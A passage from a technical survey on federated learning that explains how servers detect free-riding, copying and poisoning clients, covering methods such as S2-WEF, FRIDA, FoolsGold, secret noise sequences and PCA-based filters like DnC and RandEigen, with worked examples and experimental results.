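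The defence was less effective on a dataset of bank customers, where the model predicted a yes-or-no answer. With three free-riders sending delta-weight updates, it reduced their accuracy only from 82.88% to 70%, while guessing would give about 50%. Across all the datasets, it increased training time by an average of 23.8%.

### Clients that train at first and stop later

Chen and colleagues add up the counts over all rounds, which makes a client that never trains stand out more clearly. But if a client trains honestly at first, its early counts can hide its later fake updates. Nakamura tested this on four datasets, each in an IID and a non-IID version, with three of ten clients training for two rounds and then stopping. When those three switched to delta-weight updates, the F1 score was about 0.2 or lower in five of the eight settings.

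Using only the current round's counts raised the F1 score for scaled noise on IID handwritten digits from 0.31 to 0.93, but the score for delta-weight updates stayed at about 0.2 or lower in half of the settings. A delta-weight free-rider has to make up its table of counts. It gives the maximum count to every weight that moved more than average in the shared model's last change and zero to the rest, so the table shows which weights really moved during the previous round.

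Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, exploits the fact that the server also knows the shared model's last change. It works separately in each round:

1. The server builds the table that a delta-weight free-rider would submit.
2. It gives each client a similarity score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's table and this simulated one, divided by the distance between them.
3. It also computes Chen and colleagues' deviation score from the current round's tables.
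4. It rescales both scores using medians, which a minority of free-riders cannot easily shift, and sorts the clients into two clusters. If the clusters are not clearly separate, it flags nobody.
5. Otherwise it treats the cluster farther from the median client as suspicious. It flags that whole cluster if at least half of its members exceed the threshold for the same score.

The two scores detect different fakes. On CIFAR-10 and on Adult, a table of census records, the deviation score alone detected every client that sent scaled noise, while the similarity score detected none. Nakamura designed a stronger fake that splits the shared model's last change into as many small steps as an honest client would take, adds fresh noise at each step and counts the changes along the way. On Adult, the deviation score detected none of these stronger fakes, while the similarity score detected 99.6% of them.

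In the main experiment, one of ten clients stopped training after two rounds and sent one of five kinds of fake update instead. The experiment covered 40 settings, combining the five kinds with four datasets and two ways of distributing the data. S2-WEF's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of them. The lowest was 0.861, for scaled noise on non-IID Adult data, mainly because an honest client's table resembled the simulated one by chance in one of the five repeats. Chen and colleagues' method, restricted to the current round, scored 0 against delta-weight updates on the non-IID versions of Adult and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, it did as well as S2-WEF.

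The method still worked when a different client free-rode in each round, and when up to 40% of clients were free-riders. It assumes free-riders are a minority, because otherwise the median client would be one of them.

Even with no free-riders, S2-WEF flagged honest clients 8.8% of the time on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. At those rates, an honest partner could expect to be flagged about four times in 50 rounds on Adult and eight times in 80 rounds on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the flagged updates does little harm, as accuracy changed by at most 1.09 percentage points in Nakamura's tests, but a single flag would be poor grounds for a contract penalty.

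A more basic weakness is that the clients supply the tables themselves. The server sees only the final update and cannot work out the counts from it, because a weight can move many times and end up where it started. Chen and colleagues argue that free-riders cannot forge a convincing table because they never see an honest one, but this does not hold for a client that trained honestly for a few rounds and kept its own tables.

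Nakamura acknowledges that such a client could learn to produce realistic counts. He suggests choosing the layer at random, which would force the client to prepare forgeries for many layers. In a large model, this could take more work than honest training, but he did not test the idea. The high F1 scores therefore show only that S2-WEF detects these five fakes with the tables he constructed for them. A client with a better forgery might escape detection.

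### FRIDA: direct evidence of training

Recasens and colleagues do without records from clients by adapting two kinds of privacy attack. A membership inference attack determines whether a model was trained on a particular example. A property inference attack estimates some feature of the whole training set, such as how common each label is. The server uses these attacks, which normally threaten clients, to check whether a client trained at all.

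The membership tests use canaries, labelled examples that the server sends to every client. By default, the server sends 100 each round, and each client trains on them for three passes after training on its own data. Because the canaries are new each round, the shared model's last change contains no information about them. Tests that assign particular data to each client use the same idea.

- Loss test: the server measures how well each client's returned model predicts the canaries. A free-rider has not trained on them, so its loss is higher.
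- Cosine test: the server computes the gradient for each canary and for 100 similar examples that it did not send. It then measures the cosine similarity between each gradient and the client's update. If the client trained on the canaries, its update should be more similar to their gradients. If a statistical test finds no difference, the server flags the client.

The property tests do not require canaries. The server estimates the mix of labels in each client's data from changes in the network's last layer, where each label has its own output.

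- Consistency test: the server compares the client's estimated label mix with the one from the round before. An honest client's estimate varies by a typical amount, because its data stays the same while the batches differ. A free-rider's may vary more or less than that.
- Diversity test: the server checks how closely it can reproduce the client's label mix by blending an even mix with the average over all clients. A noise-based fake tends to give an even mix and a delta-weight update tends to give the average, so free-riders fit the blend unusually well.

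For every test except the cosine test, the server flags clients whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. This threshold is so low that the server will almost always flag someone even in a round with no free-riders, because some client has to be at least about that far from the mean.

The next table shows the average F1 scores for eight clients, one of which sent length-matched delta-weight updates. The last row is for a simple baseline that flags clients with unusually long or short updates.

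| Test | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, strongly non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Update length only | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

All four tests work well on IID data, but only the diversity test still works well when the clients' data differ strongly. This makes sense because an honest client with an unusual label mix is then easy to distinguish from a blend of the even and average mixes. The 100 labels in CIFAR-100 also help by giving the test more values to compare.

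Recasens and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that FRIDA matches or beats simple statistics in nearly all scenarios. Against noisy delta-weight updates on IID CIFAR-10, update length alone scored 0.98 and the best FRIDA test 0.89. FRIDA's advantage is clearest when the fakes have the right length or when there are many free-riders. With 100 clients and IID data, the cosine test scored between 0.90 and 0.97 against all three types of fake, whether there were 10, 20 or 40 free-riders. The test evaluates each client separately, so it does not weaken as the number of free-riders grows.

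More training on the canaries makes the loss test more accurate. Against scaled noise on IID data, its F1 score was 0.60 after one pass over the canaries, 0.88 after three and 0.99 after five. But honest clients have to do this extra training, and the server needs a supply of suitable labelled data.

The canaries also let a free-rider cheat with little computation. In these experiments, an honest client processed 4,000 examples of its own and then 100 canaries three times. A free-rider that trained only on the canaries would do about 7% of that work. Recasens and colleagues found that such a client passed the cosine test, although its loss on the canaries still differed from that of honest clients. They argue that the property tests would also catch it.

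Canary-based defenses mostly assume that free-riders cannot train even on the canaries. This assumption fails for what *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls selfish free-riders, which have the means to train. A client that stops training after a few honest rounds is a selfish free-rider, so it could train on the canaries.

The main objection to FRIDA is that it uses privacy attacks to enforce fairness, when privacy is the reason for using federated learning. This objection applies more to the property tests than to the membership tests. Checking whether a client trained on the server's own canaries reveals nothing secret, but inferring a hospital's label mix could reveal how many of its patients have a certain disease. All four tests also require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

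Recasens and colleagues reply that organisations may accept such inspection if they know about it and care enough about fair contributions. They also suggest using two servers, one that knows the clients' identities and one that sees their updates. This protects the clients only if the servers do not pool their records. The servers would also still need a way to act against a client after finding that its update is fake.

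The property tests only partly tolerate local differential privacy, in which each client limits the size of its update and adds noise to hide individual examples. At the lowest noise level tested, the diversity test scored 0.98 against scaled noise but 0.30 against noisy delta-weight updates. Neither membership test scored above 0.25 against any of the fake updates.

Clients can also give direct evidence of training by adding a watermark to the model. In *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025), each client trains its part of the model to produce a chosen wrong answer on inputs that contain a secret pattern. The client later discloses the pattern to prove that it took part. In a test with three honest clients and two free-riders, the pattern produced the chosen answer almost 0% of the time for a free-rider that resubmitted the previous round's model, and 18.53%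 of the time for one that tried to forge a pattern. A watermark shows that the client trained on the marked examples, but not that it trained on the rest of its data.

### Training on synthetic data

Some clients train as instructed but on data of little value. Lin and colleagues thought a server could easily catch a client that trained on the wrong dataset by checking its model's accuracy on test data. Synthetic data may make this harder. Lee, Gong and Kang (2025), in *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*, studied 100 clients that trained a model to recognise sleep stages from recordings of brain activity. The free-riders cut their real recordings into short pieces, used a ready-made forecasting model to predict how each piece would continue, and trained on the predictions with the original labels.

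When 30 of the 100 clients used synthetic data, the shared model's accuracy under plain averaging changed by less than 1% in relative terms. With 70, it fell by 4.1% to 9.5%, depending on the forecasting model. When all 100 used synthetic data, accuracy dropped to between 28% and 36%, from about 81% with real data, so most of the accuracy in the first two cases came from the other clients' real recordings.

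Lee and colleagues say that their free-riders deceive the system, but they did not test any free-rider detector. These clients would probably pass a canary test, because they can train on the canaries like any other client. A test of the data's variety might do better. For example, the spectral-entropy score in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* can flag a client that pads a tiny dataset with duplicates. It is also debatable whether these clients are free-riders. They do the computation, and their synthetic recordings derive from real ones and keep the real labels, so their updates may still carry some information about real patients.

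## Copied and redundant updates

A free-rider that can see other clients' updates has no need to make one up. It can send a copy, which carries real evidence of training and even passes a canary test if all clients train on the same canaries. To find copies, the server has to compare clients with each other, and the comparison can turn up four kinds of similar updates:

- Exact copies, which are equal in every entry.
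- Noisy copies, to which the copier has added random numbers as a disguise.
- Updates from Sybils that train towards one goal. Random batches make these updates differ, but they keep pointing the same way.
- Updates from honest clients whose data happen to be alike.

Only exact copies can be found by checking for equality. For the rest, the server has to decide how much similarity is too much.

### Exact copies

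Two honest updates are practically never identical, because clients train on random batches. The main exception is the zero update, which several clients might send if their training fails.

The server can search for duplicates quickly by computing a hash of each update, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any entry changes. *BF-Meta* (2024) describes a system that catches clients resubmitting old work by comparing the hash of each client's model with the hash of that client's previous model. A client that copies an update can evade any such check by changing the last decimal place of one entry.

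### How much noise hides a copy

Suppose a copier takes an update u and adds independent random noise e, whose norm is r times the norm of u. In a model with many parameters the noise is almost at right angles to u, so by Pythagoras the copy has norm ‖u‖√(1 + r²). Its cosine similarity to the original is

cos(u, u + e) ≈ ‖u‖² / (‖u‖ × ‖u‖√(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²)

Two copies with separate noise have only u in common, and both are longer than u, so

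cos(u + e₁, u + e₂) ≈ ‖u‖² / (‖u‖²(1 + r²)) = 1/(1 + r²)

| Noise relative to the update (r) | Copy and original | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Whether 0.50 is suspicious depends on how similar honest clients are. If honest pairs have a cosine of c, two noisy copies look like an honest pair once r reaches √(1/c − 1), which is 2 when c is 0.2 and 0.5 when c is 0.8. No single threshold suits every project, because c depends on the clients' data and batch size. The copier can also hide the extra length of a noisy copy by shrinking the vector back to a normal length, which doesn't change any cosine.

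Noise makes a copy less similar to every client's update, not only to its original. If honest pairs have a cosine of 0.5 and r is 1, the copy has a cosine of 0.71 with its original and 0.35 with the other clients' updates. With r = 3, these fall to 0.32 and 0.16, but the first is still twice the second. A server could therefore look for noisy copies by comparing each client's highest similarity with its typical one. This works best when honest clients are all about equally similar, which is rarely the case with non-IID data.

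The noise that copiers add to disguise their updates also harms the shared model, but Li, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)*, again concluded that it does less harm than the copying itself. With M copiers among N clients, the noise term in their bound on the final error is proportional to √M/N rather than M/N, because independent noise vectors partly cancel when the clients average them.

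Their experiments with 20 clients and handwritten digits do not clearly support that conclusion. Accuracy was 85.5% without copiers, 85.3% when 10% of clients copied and 78.1% when 20% did. With 20% of clients copying, raising the variance of the noise from 0.01 to 0.3 cut accuracy from 78.4% to 50.9%. But a variance of 0.3 means a standard deviation of 0.55 per weight, far larger than most weights in such a network, so a copier trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to choose it.

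### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues published in 2018, gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. They designed it against Sybils that poison the model, on the assumption that identities with one goal resemble each other more than honest clients do. In each round it works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far: Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ.
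2. It computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between the sums of every pair of clients, giving more weight to the output-layer parameters that most affect predictions. A client's highest similarity to any other is vᵢ.
3. It "pardons" clients that merely resemble a Sybil. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ.
4. It gives each client the weight αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ, then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps its full weight.
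5. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 by replacing αᵢ with κ(ln[αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)] + 0.5) and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. With the usual setting of κ = 1, weights below 0.38 become 0 and weights above 0.62 become 1.
6. It multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the shared model.

Summing each client's updates over rounds makes copies easier to detect because random noise partly cancels. If a copied update kept the same direction for 100 rounds and the copier added fresh noise each time, the sum of the updates would grow 100-fold and the noise only 10-fold. A noise ratio of 1 would fall to 0.1, and the cosine between two copies would rise from 0.50 to 0.99. The gain is smaller when honest updates change direction from round to round, and a copier can prevent it by reusing the same noise.

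For example, suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Honest client A has data from the class they are attacking and has a similarity of 0.7 to both. Honest client B has a similarity of 0.2 to A and 0.1 to the Sybils. Without pardoning (step 3), A would end up with a weight of 0, like the Sybils. Pardoning reduces A's highest similarity from 0.7 to 0.52, which gives A a final weight of 0.55. B keeps its full weight either way.

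Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, face photographs, network traffic records and product reviews, with 10 to 50 honest clients that each held one class. It stopped most attacks, including one with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients. They also used five Sybils to try every way of passing one digit off as another, and the model misclassified at most 2% of the targeted digits as the attacker intended. FoolsGold also worked when honest clients drew their data from the same mix of classes, because the Sybils' false labels still distinguished them from the honest clients.

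FoolsGold compares every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients make 1,225 pairs, which FoolsGold processed in less than 1.5 seconds, but 5,000 clients make about 12.5 million. Memory is also a limit, because the server has to store a summed vector for every client. For 10,000 clients and the larger digit-reading network of 1.66 million parameters, that takes about 66 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) confirmed the quadratic growth in experiments that ran out of their allotted memory. With phones, the server usually has no history to sum anyway, since a phone will likely join only once.

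### Where FoolsGold fails

FoolsGold cannot single out a lone attacker, because there is no accomplice sending similar updates. It may also penalise an honest client whose updates resemble the attacker's. This happened in the network-traffic test with one attacker, and the shared model became worse at recognising the honest client's class. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a distance-based filter for lone attackers. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time.

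Honest clients can lose their weight when a few of them are much more alike than the rest. Suppose two of ten honest hospitals serve the same city and have a similarity of 0.9, while all other pairs have 0.3. Steps 4 and 5 then give those two a weight of 0. If all ten had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, they would all keep their full weight, because step 4 rescales the weights.

FoolsGold also treats an original and its copy alike. If one client copies another's updates exactly, both get a weight of 0, so a client could silence a rival by copying it. (In the mimic attack on distance-based filters, attackers copy an honest client for the opposite reason, to give its data too much influence.)

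Sybils can disguise themselves without weakening their attack by adding noise that cancels out. If one sends the malicious update a plus noise e and the other sends a − e, the sum is still 2a. Their cosine is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r is the size of e relative to a. At r = 1 this is 0, compared with 0.50 for independent noise. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters. It failed when Fung and colleagues compared only the most important 10% or fewer, because the noise was in parts of the model that did not affect the attack. Using only 1% of the parameters made honest clients look alike too, and accuracy fell.

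A recent test shows how much the noise level matters. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths. From round 10, Sybils joined and sent a random vector. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

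| Sybils' updates | Number of Sybils | AUC with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.889 |
| Identical | 15 | 0.888 |
| Noise ratio 0.1 or 0.3 | 10 | 0.893 |
| Noise ratio 1 | 5 | 0.464 |
| Trained on real records with reversed labels | 10 | 0.892 |

The results fit the formula. Noise ratios of 0.1 and 0.3 leave the Sybils with cosines of 0.99 and 0.92, still more alike than the hospitals. A ratio of 1 reduces the cosine to 0.50, and the hospitals, which were learning the same task, then looked more like colluding clients than the Sybils did. Within 16 rounds, the five Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third to 100%. The same noise left the Sybils without close neighbours, so the distance-based filter Krum easily rejected ten of them, although it had failed against ten identical ones.

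Tertulino and colleagues therefore propose checking identities as well as updates. Hospitals are licensed, so a trusted authority can issue each hospital a digital credential, and the system can refuse updates from anyone without one. In their tests, this kept out every Sybil, whatever it sent. It did not stop a hospital with a valid credential from poisoning the model, and it would not stop such a hospital from copying another's updates.

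FoolsGold has fewer models to compare when there is no central server. Werthenbach and Pouwelse studied networks in which each client combines only its neighbours' models, and found that FoolsGold's success depended heavily on how the clients were connected. An attacker can give each honest client just one Sybil neighbour, so that the client sees no other model resembling the Sybil's. In their method, SybilWall, clients pass on signed histories of other clients' models, so that a client can compare its neighbours' models with those of more distant participants.

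### Lazy clients and secret noise sequences

Li, Shao and colleagues analysed a serverless system in which clients record their trained models on a blockchain, a shared ledger that every client can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. Clients then compete to add the next block by solving a computational puzzle, a process called mining. A lazy client copies a published model and uses the computing time it saves to mine, which may earn it a reward.

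Ma, Li and colleagues (2020), in *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain*, proposed that clients mark their work with a secret signal:

1. Before publishing, each client generates a pseudo-noise sequence, a long series of numbers that looks random to everyone else, and adds it to its parameters.
2. When the other clients' parameters arrive, it measures how strongly each set correlates with its own secret sequence.
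3. A high correlation means that the sender has copied from it. The client then publishes the sequence so that others can confirm the match.

Checking for the secret sequence is more reliable than comparing whole models because an honest client's model should be unrelated to the sequence. Suppose the sequence has half the norm of the model. A copy then has a cosine of about 0.45 with the sequence, while the cosine for an unrelated vector with 25,400 entries, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, is typically about 0.006. Even if the copier adds noise with three times the model's norm, the cosine is about 0.16.

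Ma and colleagues tested the method with 20 clients on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With a sequence of half the model's norm, the test detected 97.5% of lazy clients on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on Fashion-MNIST. A sequence of about 0.71 times the norm raised both rates above 99%, and one of about 0.35 times the norm lowered them to about 93%. When six of the 20 clients were lazy, accuracy fell by 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on Fashion-MNIST, and detection recovered most of the loss. The results are promising, but Ma and colleagues did not report how often the test flagged honest clients as lazy or how much noise the lazy clients added.

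The sequences add noise to the shared model. If 20 clients each add a sequence with half the model's norm, the average still contains noise with about 11% of the model's norm.

The method also detects a copied update only if the original client added a sequence to it. *ScaleSFL* (2022) recommends the method against a user who submits one update through several clients, but if that user trained the update, it contains no honest client's sequence to detect.

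A dishonest client could also frame an honest one. After seeing a victim's update, it could construct a "secret" sequence from the signs of the update's entries, and that sequence would correlate strongly with the update. To prevent this, clients would have to prove they chose their sequences in advance, for example by first publishing a hash of each one.

*PoFEL* (2023) applies such commitments to the models themselves. Each participant first publishes a hash of its model combined with a random number, and reveals the model only later. Anyone who waits to see another participant's model is too late to commit to a copy of it. The scheme adds no noise to training, but a lazy participant can still reuse models from earlier rounds.

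### Choosing clients that represent the rest

Honest clients with similar data can produce nearly identical updates. The server doesn't need to flag these clients, but it can avoid collecting redundant updates by choosing a few clients whose updates represent the others.

Castillo, Kaya and colleagues (2024), in *Submodular Maximization Approaches for Equitable Client Selection in Federated Learning*, explain the objective of an earlier method called DivFL. Let gᵢ be client i's gradient, and let S be the set of at most K clients that the server selects. Each client is represented by the selected client whose gradient is closest to its own. If selected client j represents γⱼ clients, including itself, the error in the total gradient has an upper limit:

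‖Σᵢ gᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼgⱼ‖ ≤ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Here i runs over all clients and j over those in S. The server looks for the set S that minimizes the right-hand side.

For example, suppose four clients have the gradients A = (4, 0), B = (4, 1), C = (4, −1) and D = (0, 3), and the server chooses two. The best pair is A and D. A represents B and C, each at a distance of 1, so the error is at most 2. The weighted sum is 3 × (4, 0) + (0, 3) = (12, 3), which happens to equal the true total.

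Finding the best set is impractical with many clients because the number of possible sets grows too fast. The server can instead use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the client that most reduces the total distance. Because the reduction in total distance is submodular (it has diminishing returns), this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction.

An exact copy of A would never be worth selecting alongside A, but it would raise A's weight γⱼ from 3 to 4, so a copier or a Sybil would keep its influence. Without the weights, the copy would have no effect, but B and C would lose their influence too. In *Adaptive Control of Client Selection and Gradient Compression for Efficient Federated Learning*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) averaged the selected updates equally, without these weights. This gave under-represented clients more influence, which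 they saw as an advantage. Their system trained up to 5.3 times as fast as other methods, although part of the gain came from compressing the updates.

The server can identify redundant updates only after receiving them. *Emulating Full Participation* (2024) has all clients take part in the first round and only a selected subset after that. Old updates are a useful guide if clients' data stay the same, but they become less accurate as the model changes.

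Castillo and colleagues also worried that the server would keep choosing the most representative clients and leave others with a poor model. They proposed two changes to the objective. SubTrunc adds a bonus for clients whose data the model handles badly, with a cap on the total bonus. UnionFL subtracts a penalty for each client the server selected in recent rounds. In their experiments, both made the model's performance more even across clients.

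Another approach chooses the clients whose gradients are least alike. In *PNCS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), every client sends a compressed summary of its gradient, and the server picks the group with the lowest average similarity. The method uses a variant of cosine similarity based on fourth powers, which gives more weight to the largest entries. A selected client must wait a few rounds before the server can choose it again. In the example with four clients, this rule would pick C and D, whose gradients point furthest apart, instead of A and D.

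In tests on CIFAR-10 with two of ten clients selected per round, PNCS reached an average accuracy of 42.8%, compared with 40.0% to 40.3% for three other selection methods. With four clients selected, all the methods reached similar final accuracy, but PNCS reached it sooner. The comparison did not include random selection or DivFL, so it does not show that choosing the least similar clients is better than choosing representative ones.

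Both approaches assume that clients are honest. A made-up update can look valuable because it differs from the others. If a fifth client in the example sent the random vector (−6, −6), the greedy method would choose A first and the random vector second, leaving out D. The server therefore has to screen out such updates before it selects for diversity.

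## Scoring updates by projection onto principal components

Pairwise comparison can find clients that resemble each other, but it is less useful for judging a client that resembles no other. A server can instead use principal component analysis to find the directions that the round's updates have in common, then compare each update with those directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the updates vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones.

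Each update then gets a projection score, which is the size of its part along the chosen components, and a residual, which is the size of its part outside them. Researchers have used both to look for poisoned updates. Whether these numbers can also be used to detect empty updates depends on details of the calculation, such as how many components the server keeps.

### How to calculate the scores

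1. The server stacks the n updates as the rows of a matrix X, which has one column for each of the d parameters.
2. It decides whether to subtract the mean update from every row. Standard principal component analysis does this, so it measures variation from the average update. Without the subtraction, the server measures from the zero update, which means from no change to the model.
3. It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and σⱼ² is the sum of all clients' squared projections onto vⱼ. This sum is the component's energy.
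4. It keeps the first r components, for example the smallest number that together hold 95% of the total energy.
5. It calculates each client's projection score pᵢ and residual eᵢ, where j runs from 1 to r:

pᵢ = √( Σⱼ (xᵢ · vⱼ)² )

eᵢ = √( ‖xᵢ‖² − pᵢ² )

The second formula is Pythagoras' theorem, since the two parts of the update are at right angles. If the server keeps every component, the residual is 0 and the score is simply the update's norm. Squaring removes the sign, so an update and its exact reverse get the same score, although one of them pushes the model the wrong way. (If the server subtracts the mean in step 2, xᵢ stands for what remains after the subtraction.)

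The standard way to find the components uses a matrix with d rows and d columns. For the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters, this matrix would have 2.8 trillion entries and take up about 11 terabytes. Because n updates can span at most n directions, the server can instead use a much smaller matrix, G = XXᵀ, which has one row and one column per client. Its entries are the dot products xᵢ · xₖ, so 100 clients require only 10,000 entries.

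The eigenvectors of G, which are the vectors that G stretches without turning, are the columns of U, and the stretching factors are the energies σⱼ². Because xᵢ · vⱼ = σⱼuᵢⱼ, the server can calculate the scores without ever computing the components:

pᵢ = √( Σⱼ σⱼ² uᵢⱼ² )

eᵢ = √( Gᵢᵢ − pᵢ² )

The server can also subtract the mean easily in this form by taking each entry of G, subtracting its row mean and column mean, and adding the mean of all entries.

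### An example with four clients

Suppose the model has three parameters and four clients send these updates:

- a = (3, 1, 0), from a client with ordinary data
- b = (3, −1, 0), from another client with ordinary data
- c = (0, 0, 2), from a client with rare data
- z = (0, 0, 0), a zero update

If the server doesn't subtract the mean, the principal components are the three axes. The first axis has energy 3² + 3² = 18, the second has 1² + (−1)² = 2, and the third has 2² = 4. The first component is therefore the first axis, and the second component is the third axis, where only c is nonzero.

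| Update | Score, r = 1 | Residual, r = 1 | Score, r = 2 | Residual, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one component, the client with rare data (c) and the client that sent nothing (z) both score 0. Ranked by residual, c is the most suspect of the four clients and z the least. With two components, c scores 2 and z still scores 0, which is the right result for detecting empty updates.

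A rule based on the share of energy does not reliably include the second component. Here the first component holds 75% of the energy and the first two hold 92%, so a 90% threshold would keep both. But if 50 clients send a, 50 send b and one sends c, the energies are 900, 100 and 4, and even a 99% threshold leaves out c's axis. As the number of ordinary clients grows, the rule becomes more likely to miss a single unusual one.

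Copies have the opposite effect. If five clients submit c, the third axis has an energy of 20 and becomes the first component. With r = 1, the copies score 2 and the two ordinary clients score 0. A single client could also make the third axis the first component by multiplying c by 2.5, which gives that axis an energy of 25. The server can prevent this by scaling every non-zero update to length 1, but then fewer copies are needed. After scaling, the first axis has an energy of 1.8 and each copy of c adds 1 to the third, so two copies are enough.

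### What subtracting the mean changes

The mean of the original four updates is (1.5, 0, 0.5). After the server subtracts it, the zero update becomes (−1.5, 0, −0.5), and the first component becomes roughly (0.92, 0, −0.38). With r = 1, the scores are 1.58 for a and b, 1.96 for c and 1.19 for z. The zero update still has the lowest score, but that score is no longer 0.

An update equal to the average would now score 0, so a low score means that an update is typical, not that it is empty. Both an honest client with ordinary data and a free-rider that sends a delta-weight update, which is the average from the previous round, may therefore get low scores.

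When honest clients agree closely, subtracting the mean can give the zero update the highest score. Suppose nine clients send almost exactly (3, 0, 0) and a tenth sends zeros. The mean is about (2.7, 0, 0), so the honest clients score about 0.3 and the zero update scores about 2.7. Without the subtraction, the honest clients would score about 3 and the zero update would score 0. A server that looks for empty updates by their low scores should therefore not subtract the mean, although most published detectors do.

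### Removing the largest scores

One of those detectors is Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed against poisoned updates. They reasoned that attackers can do serious damage only if their updates differ from the honest ones along some direction, and that this difference shows up in the first principal component. DnC works as follows:

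1. The server picks a random set of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, and ignores the others.
2. It subtracts the mean update and finds the first principal component.
3. It gives each client an outlier score, which is the square of its projection score with r = 1.
4. It removes the clients with the highest outlier scores. The number it removes is the number of attackers it expects, multiplied by a setting that is usually 1.
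5. It can repeat these steps with other random parameters. It then averages the updates of the clients that passed every time.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sampled the parameters because they estimated that a singular value decomposition takes d³ operations. With 100 clients, using the small matrix G avoids most of that computation, but sampling still prevents an attacker from knowing which parameters the server will check.

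They also proved when the method works. Let ε be the share of poisoned updates, D the distance between the mean poisoned update and the mean honest one, and s² an upper limit on the variance within each group along any direction. The first component separates the groups if

D² ≥ 6s² / ε

If 20% of the updates are poisoned, D must be at least √30 s, or about 5.5s. The gap between the groups then adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)D², which is at least 4.8s², along the line joining their means. Variation within the groups adds at most s² in any direction, so the first principal component must lie mostly along that line.

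Here, "separates" means that for some threshold, fewer than a share ε of honest updates are above it and fewer than a share ε of poisoned updates are below it. With 80 honest and 20 poisoned updates, up to 15 honest updates could be above the threshold and three poisoned ones below it. Attackers can also avoid detection by keeping their updates closer to the honest mean, but in the experiments, those that did so had little effect on accuracy.

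The main experiments used IID data, with 20% of clients malicious and aware of all the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack reduced one network's accuracy from 67.6% to 61.5% under DnC, and to 30.8% under the best earlier defence. The result is more convincing because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed the attack on DnC specifically to defeat it.

DnC did much worse on FEMNIST, a non-IID dataset of handwritten characters. Attackers who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, while attackers who did not know them reduced it to 73.9% at worst. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the failure to the honest updates pointing in different directions, which made malicious updates harder to distinguish from them.

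How well DnC works also depends on the type of attack. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) retested it with 30 clients and non-IID data in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. On Fashion-MNIST, DnC withstood several attacks on overall accuracy fairly well as long as attackers were a minority. However, it was vulnerable to two attacks designed to cause particular wrong answers. In one of these, 3DFed, some attackers send decoy models to mislead defences that reduce updates to a few dimensions.

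DnC would not help a server find empty updates in the four-client example. If the expected number of attackers were set to one, DnC would remove c, which has the highest score after the server subtracts the mean, and keep z. It also removes the expected number of attackers from every round, even if all the clients are honest.

### Repeating the removal

DnC examines only one direction for each set of sampled parameters, so attackers may escape by spreading their updates over several directions. Iterative filters deal with this by recalculating the first component after each removal. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, developed a fast version, RandEigen:

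1. The server compresses the updates with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them.
2. It finds the first principal component of the compressed updates after subtracting their mean.
3. It removes each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that component, so the farthest one always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the variance along the first component stops changing. It also stops if too few updates remain or if it reaches a fixed number of repetitions.

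Unlike earlier filters, RandEigen does not require knowing in advance how much honest updates vary. Those filters stop when the variance falls below a fixed threshold, which an attacker can exploit by staying just under it. Practical versions of those filters also process the parameters in blocks of 1,000 to save memory, which an attacker can also exploit.

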